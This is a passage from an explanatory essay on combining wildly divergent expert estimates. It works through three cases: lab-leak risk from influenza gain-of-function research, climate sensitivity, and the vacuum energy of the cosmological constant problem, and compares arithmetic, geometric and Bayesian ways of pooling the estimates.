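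For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. Even this limit is too low, because the 2,044 years include work on bacteria and work at other biosafety levels. If only a fifth of the years came from high-containment work on viruses, the limit would be 0.73%. 1/n is more defensible as a best guess. Someone who initially considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely should expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n years without an event.

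A laboratory's own infection-free record is weak evidence that its risk is very low. Suppose ten people work there full time for ten years and none is infected. The chance of that record is 37% if each person's risk of infection is 1% a year, and nearly 100% if it is 1 in 10 million. The record is therefore only 2.7 times as likely under the lower risk, although the two risks differ by a factor of 100,000.

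Missing reports are a further problem. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that laboratories usually under-report infections. They also pointed to accidental viral infections at high-containment laboratories in several other countries.

### Safeguards that fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby called two of Fouchier's reductions arbitrary, the tenfold one for extra containment and the hundredfold one for quarantine. They thought that vaccination and antiviral drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, because many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment.

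Their most damaging objection is to multiplying the reductions from antiviral treatment and quarantine, since both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If the two measures stopped every infection that was noticed, but one infection in ten went unnoticed, together they would reduce the chance of spread by a factor of only ten. Fouchier has each measure reducing the chance by a factor of 100, for a combined factor of 10,000, which is possible only if unnoticed infections are extremely rare. Rozell reports that Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, estimated that 5% to 15% of escapes would go undetected.

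An accident can also bypass several safeguards at once. In three incidents at the CDC that became public in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The original laboratory's precautions could not protect people who handled the material elsewhere.

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that researchers had used ferrets in order to learn about spread in humans. They added that this uncertainty could not reduce the risk by much. If one altered virus in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall only by a factor of four.

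In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), the virologist Fouchier accepted three of his critics' points: that the tenfold reduction was an explicit assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

### One laboratory or all of them

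Fouchier's estimate was for a single laboratory with unusual precautions, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's came from the average record of many American laboratories, so both could be roughly right. A regulator who must decide whether to allow a type of research needs a third quantity, the total risk from every laboratory that does it.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the chance of at least one escaped infection from n laboratories in y years:

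E = 1 − (1 − P₁)^(yn)

Here P₁ is the yearly chance for one laboratory. For 30 laboratories over ten years, the results were:

| Yearly chance for one laboratory | Source | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | CDC reports | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Fouchier | 0.03% |

The last row assumes that all 30 laboratories are as safe as Fouchier says his is. If one of them had the CDC rate instead, the total would rise from 0.03% to about 2%. Because the laboratories' risks add up, the arithmetic mean is the right average across laboratories, even if another method is better for combining experts' opinions about a single laboratory.

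Fouchier replied that just over a handful of laboratories did this research, all with rigorous precautions. In public comments to the US biosecurity advisory board, Klotz answered that he had counted work on SARS and MERS as well as influenza, while Fouchier had counted only influenza (the comments are in a collection that opens with the Foundation for Vaccine Research's *Where Should the Red Lines Be Drawn?*, 2015). *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a later count, which found 14 laboratories working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. Using 14 instead of 30 would roughly halve Klotz's total.

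The chance that an infection would spread mattered far more. Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument, but put the chance that an escaped infection would cause a pandemic at 10%. Assuming 140 million deaths in a pandemic, this gave 4,200 expected deaths over the ten years. Fouchier put the chance of onward transmission below 1 in 100,000, which would reduce the expected deaths to less than one. Changing the number of laboratories or the type of average could not settle a disagreement of that size.

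### Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply by applying a general argument about tiny probabilities to Fouchier's estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which the *Journal of Risk Research* published in 2010, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

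P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an estimate of 10^-12 and thinks the risk would be 10^-3 if the argument were wrong. Then

P(X) = 10^-12 × 0.99 + 10^-3 × 0.01 ≈ 10^-5

The answer is ten million times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Replacing 10^-12 with 10^-20 would barely change the answer.

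The correction matters only when the estimate is very low. If the calculated risk is 10%, a 1% chance of error can only move it to between 9.9% and 10.9%. The correction also tends to raise a very low estimate, because almost any other value is higher than 10^-12, although the true risk could in principle be lower.

Ord and colleagues offer several rough guides to how often arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in top journals. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. Lipsitch and Inglesby's editorial mistakenly puts the lowest death toll from a pandemic at 2 million, but the inputs beside it (24% of 7 billion people infected, of whom 1% die) give about 17 million. The mistake did not affect their expected death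 tolls, which match a figure of 20 million.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis put the yearly chance that an American collider would destroy the Earth by creating a hypothetical form of matter at less than 2 × 10^-9. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a world that has survived. Their corrected limit was 10^-12, lower than the original. Experts can therefore miss a serious flaw, but fixing one doesn't necessarily raise the estimated risk.

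An estimate can be so small that it is uninformative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance that the physics behind this figure is wrong must be vastly greater.

### How the correction compares with averaging

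The correction is a linear pool of two estimates, with weights that represent trust in the argument. The arithmetic and geometric means of the same two estimates therefore each correspond to some level of trust. The table uses 10^-12 for Fouchier's estimate and 10^-3 for Lipsitch and Inglesby's:

| Trust in the estimate of 10^-12 | Combined yearly risk per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% (arithmetic mean) | 5 × 10^-4 |
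| 90% | 10^-4 |
| 99% | 10^-5 |
| 99.9% | 10^-6 |
| 99.997% (geometric mean) | 3 × 10^-8 |

The geometric mean heavily favors Fouchier's estimate, though it looks like a compromise. Someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is right would get the same answer only by giving Lipsitch and Inglesby's a 1 in 32,000 chance. That much confidence in Fouchier's argument is hard to justify, because it relies on four assumed factors and ordinary scientific papers are wrong much more often than 1 time in 32,000. The arithmetic mean weights the two estimates equally, ignoring any reason to trust one more than the other. Both means leave out the most important judgment, how likely Fouchier's reasoning is to be sound.

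### Is the fallback number just a guess?

The risk if the argument is wrong, 10^-3 in this example, may itself be a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders "we really have very little idea" what it should be. With 99% trust in the argument, assuming 10^-5 gives an overall risk of 10^-7, and assuming 10^-7 gives 10^-9. But even 10^-9 is 1,000 times Fouchier's estimate, so the correction can show that a tiny estimate is untrustworthy without providing a reliable replacement.

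A better fallback accounts for how the argument might fail. If quarantine reduces spread tenfold instead of a hundredfold, an estimate of 10^-12 rises only to 10^-11. A risk near 10^-3 would require most of the safeguards to fail together, for example because a worker catches the virus in another building without anyone noticing. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and one in ten errors would be this serious. The fallback is then about 10^-4, and multiplying it by 1% gives a corrected risk of about 10^-6.

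Estimates of the laboratory risk can start from accident records, while the collider estimates had no comparable starting point. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate could also be wrong, but allowing for that changes the result much less. Even a 50% chance that they are wrong and the true risk is negligible would only halve their figure.

Critics have also worried that the correction would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't apply to influenza research, because an infected worker could plausibly start an outbreak. The correction also doesn't make every small probability suspect. Lottery operators rely on odds below one in a million, and repeated draws test their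 reasoning.

Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own argument. In their example, the correction raises an estimate from 10^-9 to 10^-6. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original estimate should be kept, the combined estimate is still about 10^-7.

Independent arguments can bring the estimated risk back down. Physicists had three arguments that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe: they would evaporate, any stable ones would keep an electric charge, and if stable, neutral ones were possible, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Fouchier's precautions are not independent in this way, because several of them work only if someone notices the accident.

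### How official assessments handled the absolute risk

The US National Institutes of Health paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon mostly avoided the disputed number. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the biosecurity board that the firm had measured the change in risk when scientists work with altered viruses instead of natural ones. If an alteration doubles the chance that an escaped virus spreads, it doubles the risk whether the original risk was 10^-3 or 10^-12. This comparison can be made without knowing the accident rate, but it doesn't provide the information needed to decide whether the doubled risk is acceptable.

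Gryphon did include a short calculation of absolute risk. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) explains that the firm looked for infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years and found none. It then assumed that three had gone unreported, and concluded that these laboratories together might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is also the 95% upper limit on the expected number of infections when none are observed.

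Those laboratories mostly studied seasonal flu. Klotz adjusted the figures for modified bird flu under stricter precautions and got a yearly pandemic risk of 1.8 × 10^-7 per laboratory. He thought this was probably 50 times too low, because Gryphon had required an infection to cause a local outbreak before it could cause a pandemic. His figure is about three times the geometric mean of the two sides' estimates per laboratory, but it can't confirm that average because it depends on three infections that nobody observed.

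Other analysts have treated Gryphon's numbers as firmer than Gryphon did. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) starts with a yearly probability of 0.002% to 0.1% for an accidental pandemic from American research. It doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

Casagrande told the journalist Michael Schulson, in Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, that the report had explained why calculating absolute risk was "a bad idea". Klotz thought the data were good enough, and estimated a 2.37% chance that laboratories like Fouchier's would start a pandemic within five years. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for research to fill the gaps in the data. Casagrande's team has since begun watching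 people in clinical settings and in simulators to measure how often they spill things and fail to follow protocols. These measurements could replace some of the assumed factors, but Casagrande doubts that they would capture rarer failures, such as a worker who travels despite knowing about a possible exposure.

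## Early estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Estimates published between 1896 and 1980 ranged from about 0.25 °C to about 10 °C, a factor of 40. That is much smaller than the factor of two billion in the dispute over influenza laboratories, but the range still runs from warming that would hardly matter to warming that would be catastrophic. Scientists removed the extremes by finding a mistake in the physics, which no averaging rule could have found.

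### Seven estimates and their assumptions

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth loses heat to space. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation of how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, working by hand, and got about 6 °C. *By the Light of the Silvery Moon* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011) explains that he worked out how strongly the air absorbs infrared from another scientist's measurements of moonlight. He also assumed that relative humidity would stay constant, which means that warmer air contains more water vapour, a greenhouse gas that amplifies the warming. The moonlight data overstated carbon dioxide's effect, but treating the whole atmosphere as one layer understated it, so these two large errors partly cancelled.

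In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), the British engineer Guy Callendar calculated how much extra "sky radiation" would reach the ground and estimated about 2 °C of warming. According to *The Sky is Rising!* by Archer and Pierrehumbert, he kept the air temperature fixed and left out the extra water vapour. Plass (1956), in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, did the same with better absorption data and got 3.6 °C.

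In *On the influence of changes in the CO2 concentration in air*, Möller (1963) pointed out that water vapour absorbs some of the same wavelengths as carbon dioxide, which cut the estimated warming to 1.5 °C. When Möller let water vapour increase to keep relative humidity constant, the estimate rose to about 10 °C. But a 3% change in water vapour, or a 1% change in cloudiness, could cancel the effect of 10% more carbon dioxide. Möller concluded that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change was very doubtful.

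In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a calculation of warming that included the heat rising air carries up from the surface. They got 2.36 °C assuming constant relative humidity (Jarnestad 2021, *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere*), and 1.33 °C assuming a constant amount of water vapour.

Two much lower estimates followed. In 1979 Reginald Newell and Thomas Dopplick estimated that the tropics would warm by less than 0.25 °C. They assumed that evaporation from tropical seas strongly limits warming. Flannery, Callegari and Hoffert later built this idea into a model in *Energy Balance Models Incorporating Evaporative Buffering of Equatorial Thermal Response*. In 1980 Sherwood Idso estimated a warming of 0.26 °C for the whole world by multiplying the extra radiation that would reach the ground, 2.28 watts per square metre, by the warming from each watt per square metre, 0.113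 °C. Idso had derived the second figure from natural events such as the arrival of moist summer air over Phoenix, Arizona.

| Estimate | Warming for a doubling | Where the calculation balanced energy | Extra water vapour as the air warms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius (1896) | 6 °C | Surface and top of the atmosphere | Yes |
| Callendar (1938) | 2 °C | Surface | No |
| Plass (1956) | 3.6 °C | Surface | No |
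| Möller (1963) | 10 °C, or 1.5 °C without extra water vapour | Surface | Yes, for the higher figure |
| Manabe and Wetherald (1967) | 2.4 °C | Top of the atmosphere, with the surface linked to the air | Yes |
| Newell and Dopplick (1979) | Under 0.25 °C, tropics only | Surface | Not fully |
| Idso (1980) | 0.26 °C | Surface | Only as far as local measurements reflected it |

### Balancing energy in the wrong place

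Five of the seven estimates came from balancing energy at the Earth's surface. Extra carbon dioxide makes the air send more radiation down, and the scientists calculated how much the ground must warm to shed the extra energy. But the ground and the air just above it exchange heat so readily that neither can warm much without the other. In *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) report that a one-degree difference between ground and air drives about ten times as much heat between them as one degree of overall warming sends out to space.

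The energy balance at the top of the atmosphere therefore sets the temperature. More carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, so the Earth absorbs more energy than it loses. The surface and the whole lower atmosphere warm together until the balance is restored.

A calculation that keeps the air temperature fixed leaves out this main effect, so its answer depends on what it assumes about evaporation and humidity. If the ground can lose the extra heat only by radiating it, as Plass assumed, the calculated warming is large. If evaporation carries the heat into air that never gets warmer, the calculated warming is almost zero. The same mistake could therefore produce answers that were too high, too low or about right. Plass had calculated the number he needed, the drop in outgoing radiation, but never used it. In *Plass and the Surface Budget Fallacy*, the climate scientist Raymond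 Pierrehumbert, writing as raypierre (2010), reads from one of Plass's graphs that a doubling of carbon dioxide cuts this radiation by 3.2 watts per square metre, close to the modern value.

The top-of-atmosphere balance has a simple formula, which Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, used in 1979:

ΔT = ΔQ/λ

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔQ is the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. The feedback parameter λ is the extra heat the Earth sends to space per degree of warming. Charney's group estimated λ at 1.7 watts per square metre per degree, which gives a warming of 2.4 °C. Idso's warming per watt implies that the surface sheds 8.8 watts per square metre for each degree. Idso's estimate of the warming was about nine times lower than the Charney group's, partly because the heating was 1.8 times smaller but mostly because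 the heat loss per degree was 5.2 times larger.

A US National Research Council panel examined the two low estimates and, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), called the studies "flawed and incomplete". The American Institute of Physics reported that panel members put Idso's own data into climate models and got the models' usual predictions. The panel members objected that measurements over a small area and a short time could not show how the whole planet would respond. *Surface temperature sensitivity to increased atmospheric CO2* (Kandel, 1981) showed that a surface calculation can agree with the models if it treats the atmosphere's feedbacks separately from the original disturbance. Balancing energy at the surface is therefore valid in principle, but it is easy to do incompletely.

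The dissenting scientists read the panel's report before publication and did not change their minds. Idso (1998) still put the sensitivity at only about 0.4 °C in *CO2-induced global warming*. Temperature records have since shown that these estimates were too low. Carbon dioxide has risen by about half since the 19th century, which would have caused at most 0.15 °C of warming if the sensitivity were 0.25 °C, but the Earth has warmed by about 1.4 °C. Other greenhouse gases contributed, but pollution particles that reflect sunlight offset part of the warming.

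Averaging the seven estimates would not have removed the mistake. Their arithmetic mean is 3.5 °C, their geometric mean 1.8 °C and their median 2.4 °C. The arithmetic mean is close to the modern best estimate of 3 °C, but only because Möller's 10 °C offsets the two lowest figures. An equal-weight linear pool would have given a 29% probability to warming of about a quarter of a degree and a 14% probability to 10 °C. Evaluators who weighted assumptions, as on a logic tree, could have given the assumption of fixed air temperatures almost no weight once they understood what was wrong with it.

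This would also have removed the estimates by Callendar and Plass, which turned out to be fairly accurate, but by luck, so they were not good evidence for a sensitivity of 2 to 4 °C. A correct method can also give an inaccurate number. Arrhenius balanced energy in both places and still got about twice the modern figure. Jeevanjee and colleagues note that Manabe and Wetherald's success was also partly luck, because errors in their treatment of radiation offset the cloud and ice feedbacks they had left out.

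Ground and air temperatures are usually closely linked, but there are exceptions. After a nuclear war, smoke high in the atmosphere could absorb so much sunlight that the air stopped mixing, and the ground would cool while the smoke layer warmed.

### How the Charney report reached 1.5 to 4.5 °C

In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the White House science office. They estimated the sensitivity in two ways.

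One early estimate used the formula ΔT = ΔQ/λ, where ΔT is the warming, ΔQ is the extra heat trapped by carbon dioxide, and λ is how much more heat the Earth loses for each degree it warms. If the Earth simply radiated more as it warmed, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1 °C. Extra water vapour traps some of that radiation and reduces λ to about 2, which doubles the warming. Melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight, which reduces λ by about another 0.3, to 1.7. With an uncertainty of 0.8 either way, λ lies between 0.9 and 2.5, and the warming between 1.6 and 4.5 °C.

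The second estimate, on which the group mainly relied, used five simulations with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere. Manabe's team in Princeton had run three of them, which gave warming of about 3, 3 and 2 °C. James Hansen's team at NASA had run the other two, which gave 3.5 and 3.9 °C. Only one of the five had been published.

The simple average is 3.1 °C, but Charney's group instead considered whether each model's errors made its estimate too high or too low. Hansen's models carried too much moisture to high altitudes and put the edge of the snow and ice too close to the equator, and both errors exaggerate warming. Manabe's models probably carried too little moisture upwards, and two of them put the snow and ice too close to the poles. The group therefore took 2 °C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound. It then reduced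 the lower bound by 0.5 °C to allow for other errors and raised the upper bound by 1 °C because the effect of high clouds was especially uncertain. The result was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

Charney and colleagues called the model bounds "at best informed guesses" and did not clearly state how likely the true value was to fall within their final range. They described the uncertainty as a "probable error" of 1.5 °C, which in statistics traditionally means a 50% chance that the true value is within 1.5 °C of the estimate. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, as its likely range.

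### Sixteen experts in 1995

Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists in the 1990s and published their probability distributions in 1995. Fifteen put most of their probability between about 1 and 5 °C. The other expected only about 0.3 °C and gave a very narrow range. By the formula above, this would require λ to be about 13, more than three times its value without feedbacks, so some process would have to counteract warming very strongly.

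Morgan and Keith questioned the scientists separately. CCSP (2008) describes this as an advantage, because group discussion can discourage people from expressing extreme views. But separate interviews also prevent a panel from finding out whether an extreme view depends on a mistake. Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, raise a more basic doubt about whether probabilities can represent everything climate experts know and don't know.

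### Combining evidence instead of opinions

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues published an assessment that combined three kinds of evidence. The first was research on individual feedbacks, such as those from clouds and water vapour. The second was the warming since the 19th century, and the third was the climate of the distant past. If the three are independent, Bayes' theorem multiplies them:

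P(S | all evidence) ∝ P(S) × P(E₁ | S) × P(E₂ | S) × P(E₃ | S)

S is the sensitivity, E₁ to E₃ are the three kinds of evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The combined estimate can be much narrower than any one line of evidence gives. For example, combining three independent measurements of λ, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, gives a standard deviation of 0.35. An equal-weight logarithmic pool of the same three curves would leave it at 0.6.

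Sherwood and colleagues found a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. None of the three kinds of evidence fitted well with a value below 2 °C. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C came from the last ice age, which would have been colder if the climate were that sensitive. The IPCC drew on this work in 2021, when it gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

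Scientists still disagree, but by a factor of about two. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis revised some of Sherwood's inputs and statistical methods and got a central estimate of 2.2 °C. In 2023 Hansen and colleagues argued for 4.8 °C, mainly from evidence about ice ages. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues accounted for how ice sheets had changed the pattern of ocean cooling and got 2.9 °C.

### One pair of estimates, three averages

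Suppose two equally trusted experts estimate the sensitivity at 1 °C and 10 °C. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 °C and the geometric mean is 3.2 °C. But the experts could instead report the feedback parameter, λ. With ΔQ at 4, their values of λ are 4 and 0.4. These average 2.2, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.8 °C. The highest of the three averages is about three times the lowest, even though the experts' views are the same in each case.

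The scale also determines which outliers matter. If 15 experts say 3 °C and one says 0.3 °C, the average sensitivity is 2.8 °C and the geometric mean is 2.6 °C. Averaging the feedback parameters (λ) gives 1.9 °C, because the lone expert's λ of 13 is ten times everyone else's. Low estimates of warming influence the average on the feedback scale much as high estimates do on the ordinary scale.

One reason to work with the feedback parameter λ is that the contributions of water vapour, ice and clouds to it add up, so errors in λ are often roughly symmetrical. The corresponding errors in warming are not symmetrical, so Charney's equal margins around λ put the upper limit 2.1 °C above the central estimate and the lower limit only 0.8 °C below it. However, people experience the warming rather than λ. If damage rises with the square of the warming, the average damage at 1 °C and 10 °C equals the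 damage at 7.1 °C, which is higher than all three averages. A linear pool avoids this problem because it gives the same answer on any scale.

### The dispute over uniform priors

The choice of scale also affects the starting distribution, or prior, in a Bayesian analysis. Many studies in the 2000s used a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every interval of the same width. A prior that is uniform in sensitivity is not uniform in feedback, so it is not neutral between the two scales.

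Suppose the sensitivity must be between 1 and 10 °C, and new evidence puts λ at 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3 °C. The table shows the effect of three priors:

| Prior is uniform in | Median before the evidence | Chance of more than 6 °C, before the evidence | Chance of more than 6 °C, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5.5 °C | 44% | 19% |
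| The logarithm of sensitivity | 3.2 °C | 22% | 10% |
| Feedback | 1.8 °C | 7% | 4.5% |

The three medians are the three averages of 1 °C and 10 °C. Given the same evidence, extreme warming is about four times as likely under the first prior (19%) as under the last (4.5%). These probabilities also depend on the 10 °C ceiling. Raising it to 20 °C increases the probability to 28% under the first prior, but only to 5.4% under the last.

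In 2005, David Frame and colleagues argued that no prior is neutral for every purpose, so analysts should use one that is uniform in the quantity they want to forecast. For climate sensitivity, that means a prior uniform in sensitivity.

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves rejected this advice in 2011. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C gives a 70% chance of more than 6 °C of warming before anyone looks at the evidence, and hardly any climate scientist believed the chance was that high. They argued that the high chances of extreme warming in many studies came largely from this prior. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4 °C. Their approach risks counting temperature records twice, because experts' prior opinions may already reflect the records used as evidence in the analysis.

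The choice of prior matters less when there is more evidence. For their main result, Sherwood and colleagues used a prior that was uniform in the feedbacks, and they also tried one that was uniform in climate sensitivity. Across all their tests, the upper end of the 90% range rose from 4.7 °C to at most 5.7 °C.

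## The energy of empty space

Theoretical estimates of the energy of empty space differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, compared with a factor of 40 for the estimates of climate sensitivity. The best-known estimate is about 10^120 times the value that astronomers measured in 1998. Physicists call this mismatch the cosmological constant problem and have not solved it. *The Cosmological Constant Problem* (2026), an introductory paper, argues that the difficulty is conceptual as well as technical.

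### What vacuum energy is

In quantum physics, a vibrating object can never be completely still. Its lowest possible energy is ½hf, where f is its frequency and h is Planck's constant. Quantum field theory describes each kind of particle as a field that fills all of space, and a field behaves like an infinite collection of vibrating objects. Space therefore has some energy even when it contains no particles.

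Most of physics depends only on differences in energy, so physicists can usually ignore this background. But in general relativity all energy produces gravity. Vacuum energy has the same density everywhere and does not thin out as space expands, so it acts like the cosmological constant, a number in Einstein's equations that can make the expansion of the universe speed up. Martin (2012), in *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About The Cosmological Constant Problem*, writes the constant that astronomers observe as a sum:

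Λ(observed) = Λ(bare) + 8πG × (vacuum energy density)

Here G is the strength of gravity, in units where the speed of light is 1. No theory determines the bare constant, so it could in principle cancel the vacuum energy.

### How the assumptions determine the answer

Adding up the lowest energies of all the vibrations gives infinity, because there is no highest frequency. The usual remedy is to stop at some energy M, above which physicists don't trust their theories. For a field whose particles are much lighter than M, the density is then

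ρ ≈ M⁴/(16π²)

Particle physicists measure the cutoff M in GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV) and the density in GeV⁴. Because the density scales with the fourth power of M, raising the cutoff tenfold raises the density 10,000-fold. The table compares the densities for several cutoffs with the measured density, about 10^-47 GeV⁴.

| Assumption | Density (GeV⁴) | Multiple of the measured density |
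|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at the Planck scale (1.2 × 10^19 GeV), where quantum effects on gravity should become strong | 10^74 | 10^121 |
| Cutoff at 10^16 GeV, where some theories merge the other forces | 6 × 10^61 | 6 × 10^108 |
| Cutoff at 1,000 GeV, an energy that colliders have reached | 6 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^56 |
| Cutoff at the electron's mass (0.0005 GeV) | 4 × 10^-16 | 4 × 10^31 |
| Martin's calculation, with no cutoff | −2 × 10^8 | −2 × 10^55 |

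With a cutoff at the Planck scale, published calculations of the energy density of empty space exceed the measured value by a factor of between about 10^118 and 10^123, depending on how physicists define that scale and whether they keep the factor of 16π². To match the measured density, the cutoff would have to be about 0.006 electronvolts, roughly 1/400 of the energy of a photon of green light. Physicists understand nature very well at such low energies, so Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, finds it hard to reconcile the simplest kind of solution with known physics.

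Martin argues that the cutoff method is wrong. It breaks a symmetry of special relativity, and as a result the calculated vacuum has a pressure of one third of its density, like light. The pressure of a real vacuum must be minus its density. Martin instead uses a standard technique that preserves the symmetry, and gets

ρ = sum over all particles of nᵢmᵢ⁴/(64π²) × ln(mᵢ²/μ²)

where mᵢ is a particle's mass, nᵢ counts its possible states (with a minus sign for particles such as electrons and quarks), and μ is a reference energy that the physicist has to choose. The answer now depends on the masses of real particles, and light contributes nothing because its particles have no mass. Martin puts the remaining mismatch at about 54 orders of magnitude, although his rounded figures give 55. This lower figure relies on an assumption of its own, that no much heavier particles are waiting to be discovered.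 A single particle with a mass of 10^16 GeV would contribute more than 10^100 times the measured density.

Martin estimates that the Higgs field also adds about −10^55 times the critical density (the total density at which space is flat), and the strong nuclear force about 10^45 times. Contributions with different signs might cancel, but Weinberg (2000) points out in *The Cosmological Constant Problems* that the cancellation would have to be accurate to 120 decimal places. *Precision Cosmology and the Landscape* calls such an arrangement overwhelmingly unlikely.

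Physicists had good reason to take cutoff arguments seriously. Craig describes how Gaillard and Lee used a similar one in 1974 to predict that the then-undiscovered charm quark had a mass of at most about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters found it the same year, at about 1.2 GeV. Performance weighting based on such successes would have given cutoff arguments a high weight, even though they fail for the vacuum.

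### When zero is a serious answer

Astronomers knew from the expansion of the universe that the density of the vacuum could not be much above 10^-47 GeV⁴, so nobody believed that it was 10^120 times the measured value. Garriga and Vilenkin wrote in a 1999 paper, *On likely values of the cosmological constant*, that until shortly before then almost everyone had thought the constant must be exactly zero. An undiscovered symmetry might make all the contributions cancel exactly, which seemed more plausible than a cancellation that left a tiny remainder.

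Logarithmic averaging cannot handle an estimate of zero, or a negative estimate such as Martin's, because neither has a logarithm. Analysts sometimes replace a zero with a very small number, but then the result depends on the number they choose. Suppose one physicist estimates 10^120 times the measured density and another estimates zero. Replacing the zero with 10^-10 gives a geometric mean of 10^55, while replacing it with 10^-300 gives 10^-90. Replacing it with 10^-120 gives the measured density, but only someone who already knew that density would have a reason to choose 10^-120.

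The arithmetic mean has the opposite problem. If 99 physicists say zero and one says 10^120, the mean is 10^118. A linear pool can represent the disagreement by assigning 99% probability to exactly zero and 1% to 10^120, but it assigns none to the values in between, where the answer was. It is better to ask experts separately how likely the quantity is to be exactly zero and how large it would be if it isn't. They can then give the second answer as a distribution on a logarithmic scale, without the analyst ever having to take the logarithm of zero.

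### The measurement

In 1998 two teams of astronomers used exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae to measure how the expansion of the universe had changed. These stars all reach nearly the same true brightness, so their apparent brightness shows how far away they are. Their redshift z, the stretching of their light, shows how much space has expanded since the explosion. For small redshifts, the distance is

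d = (c/H₀) × [z + ½(1 − q₀)z² + …]

where c is the speed of light, H₀ is the present expansion rate, and q₀ is negative if the expansion is speeding up. Martin cites a measured q₀ of −0.67 ± 0.25. In a flat universe that contains only matter and vacuum energy, q₀ equals half of matter's share of the total density minus the vacuum's share. The vacuum's share is therefore (0.5 + 0.67)/1.5, or 78%, with an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points. Later measurements put it at about 70%, which makes the vacuum's density about 2.3 times that of matter. It is equivalent to the mass of roughly four hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.

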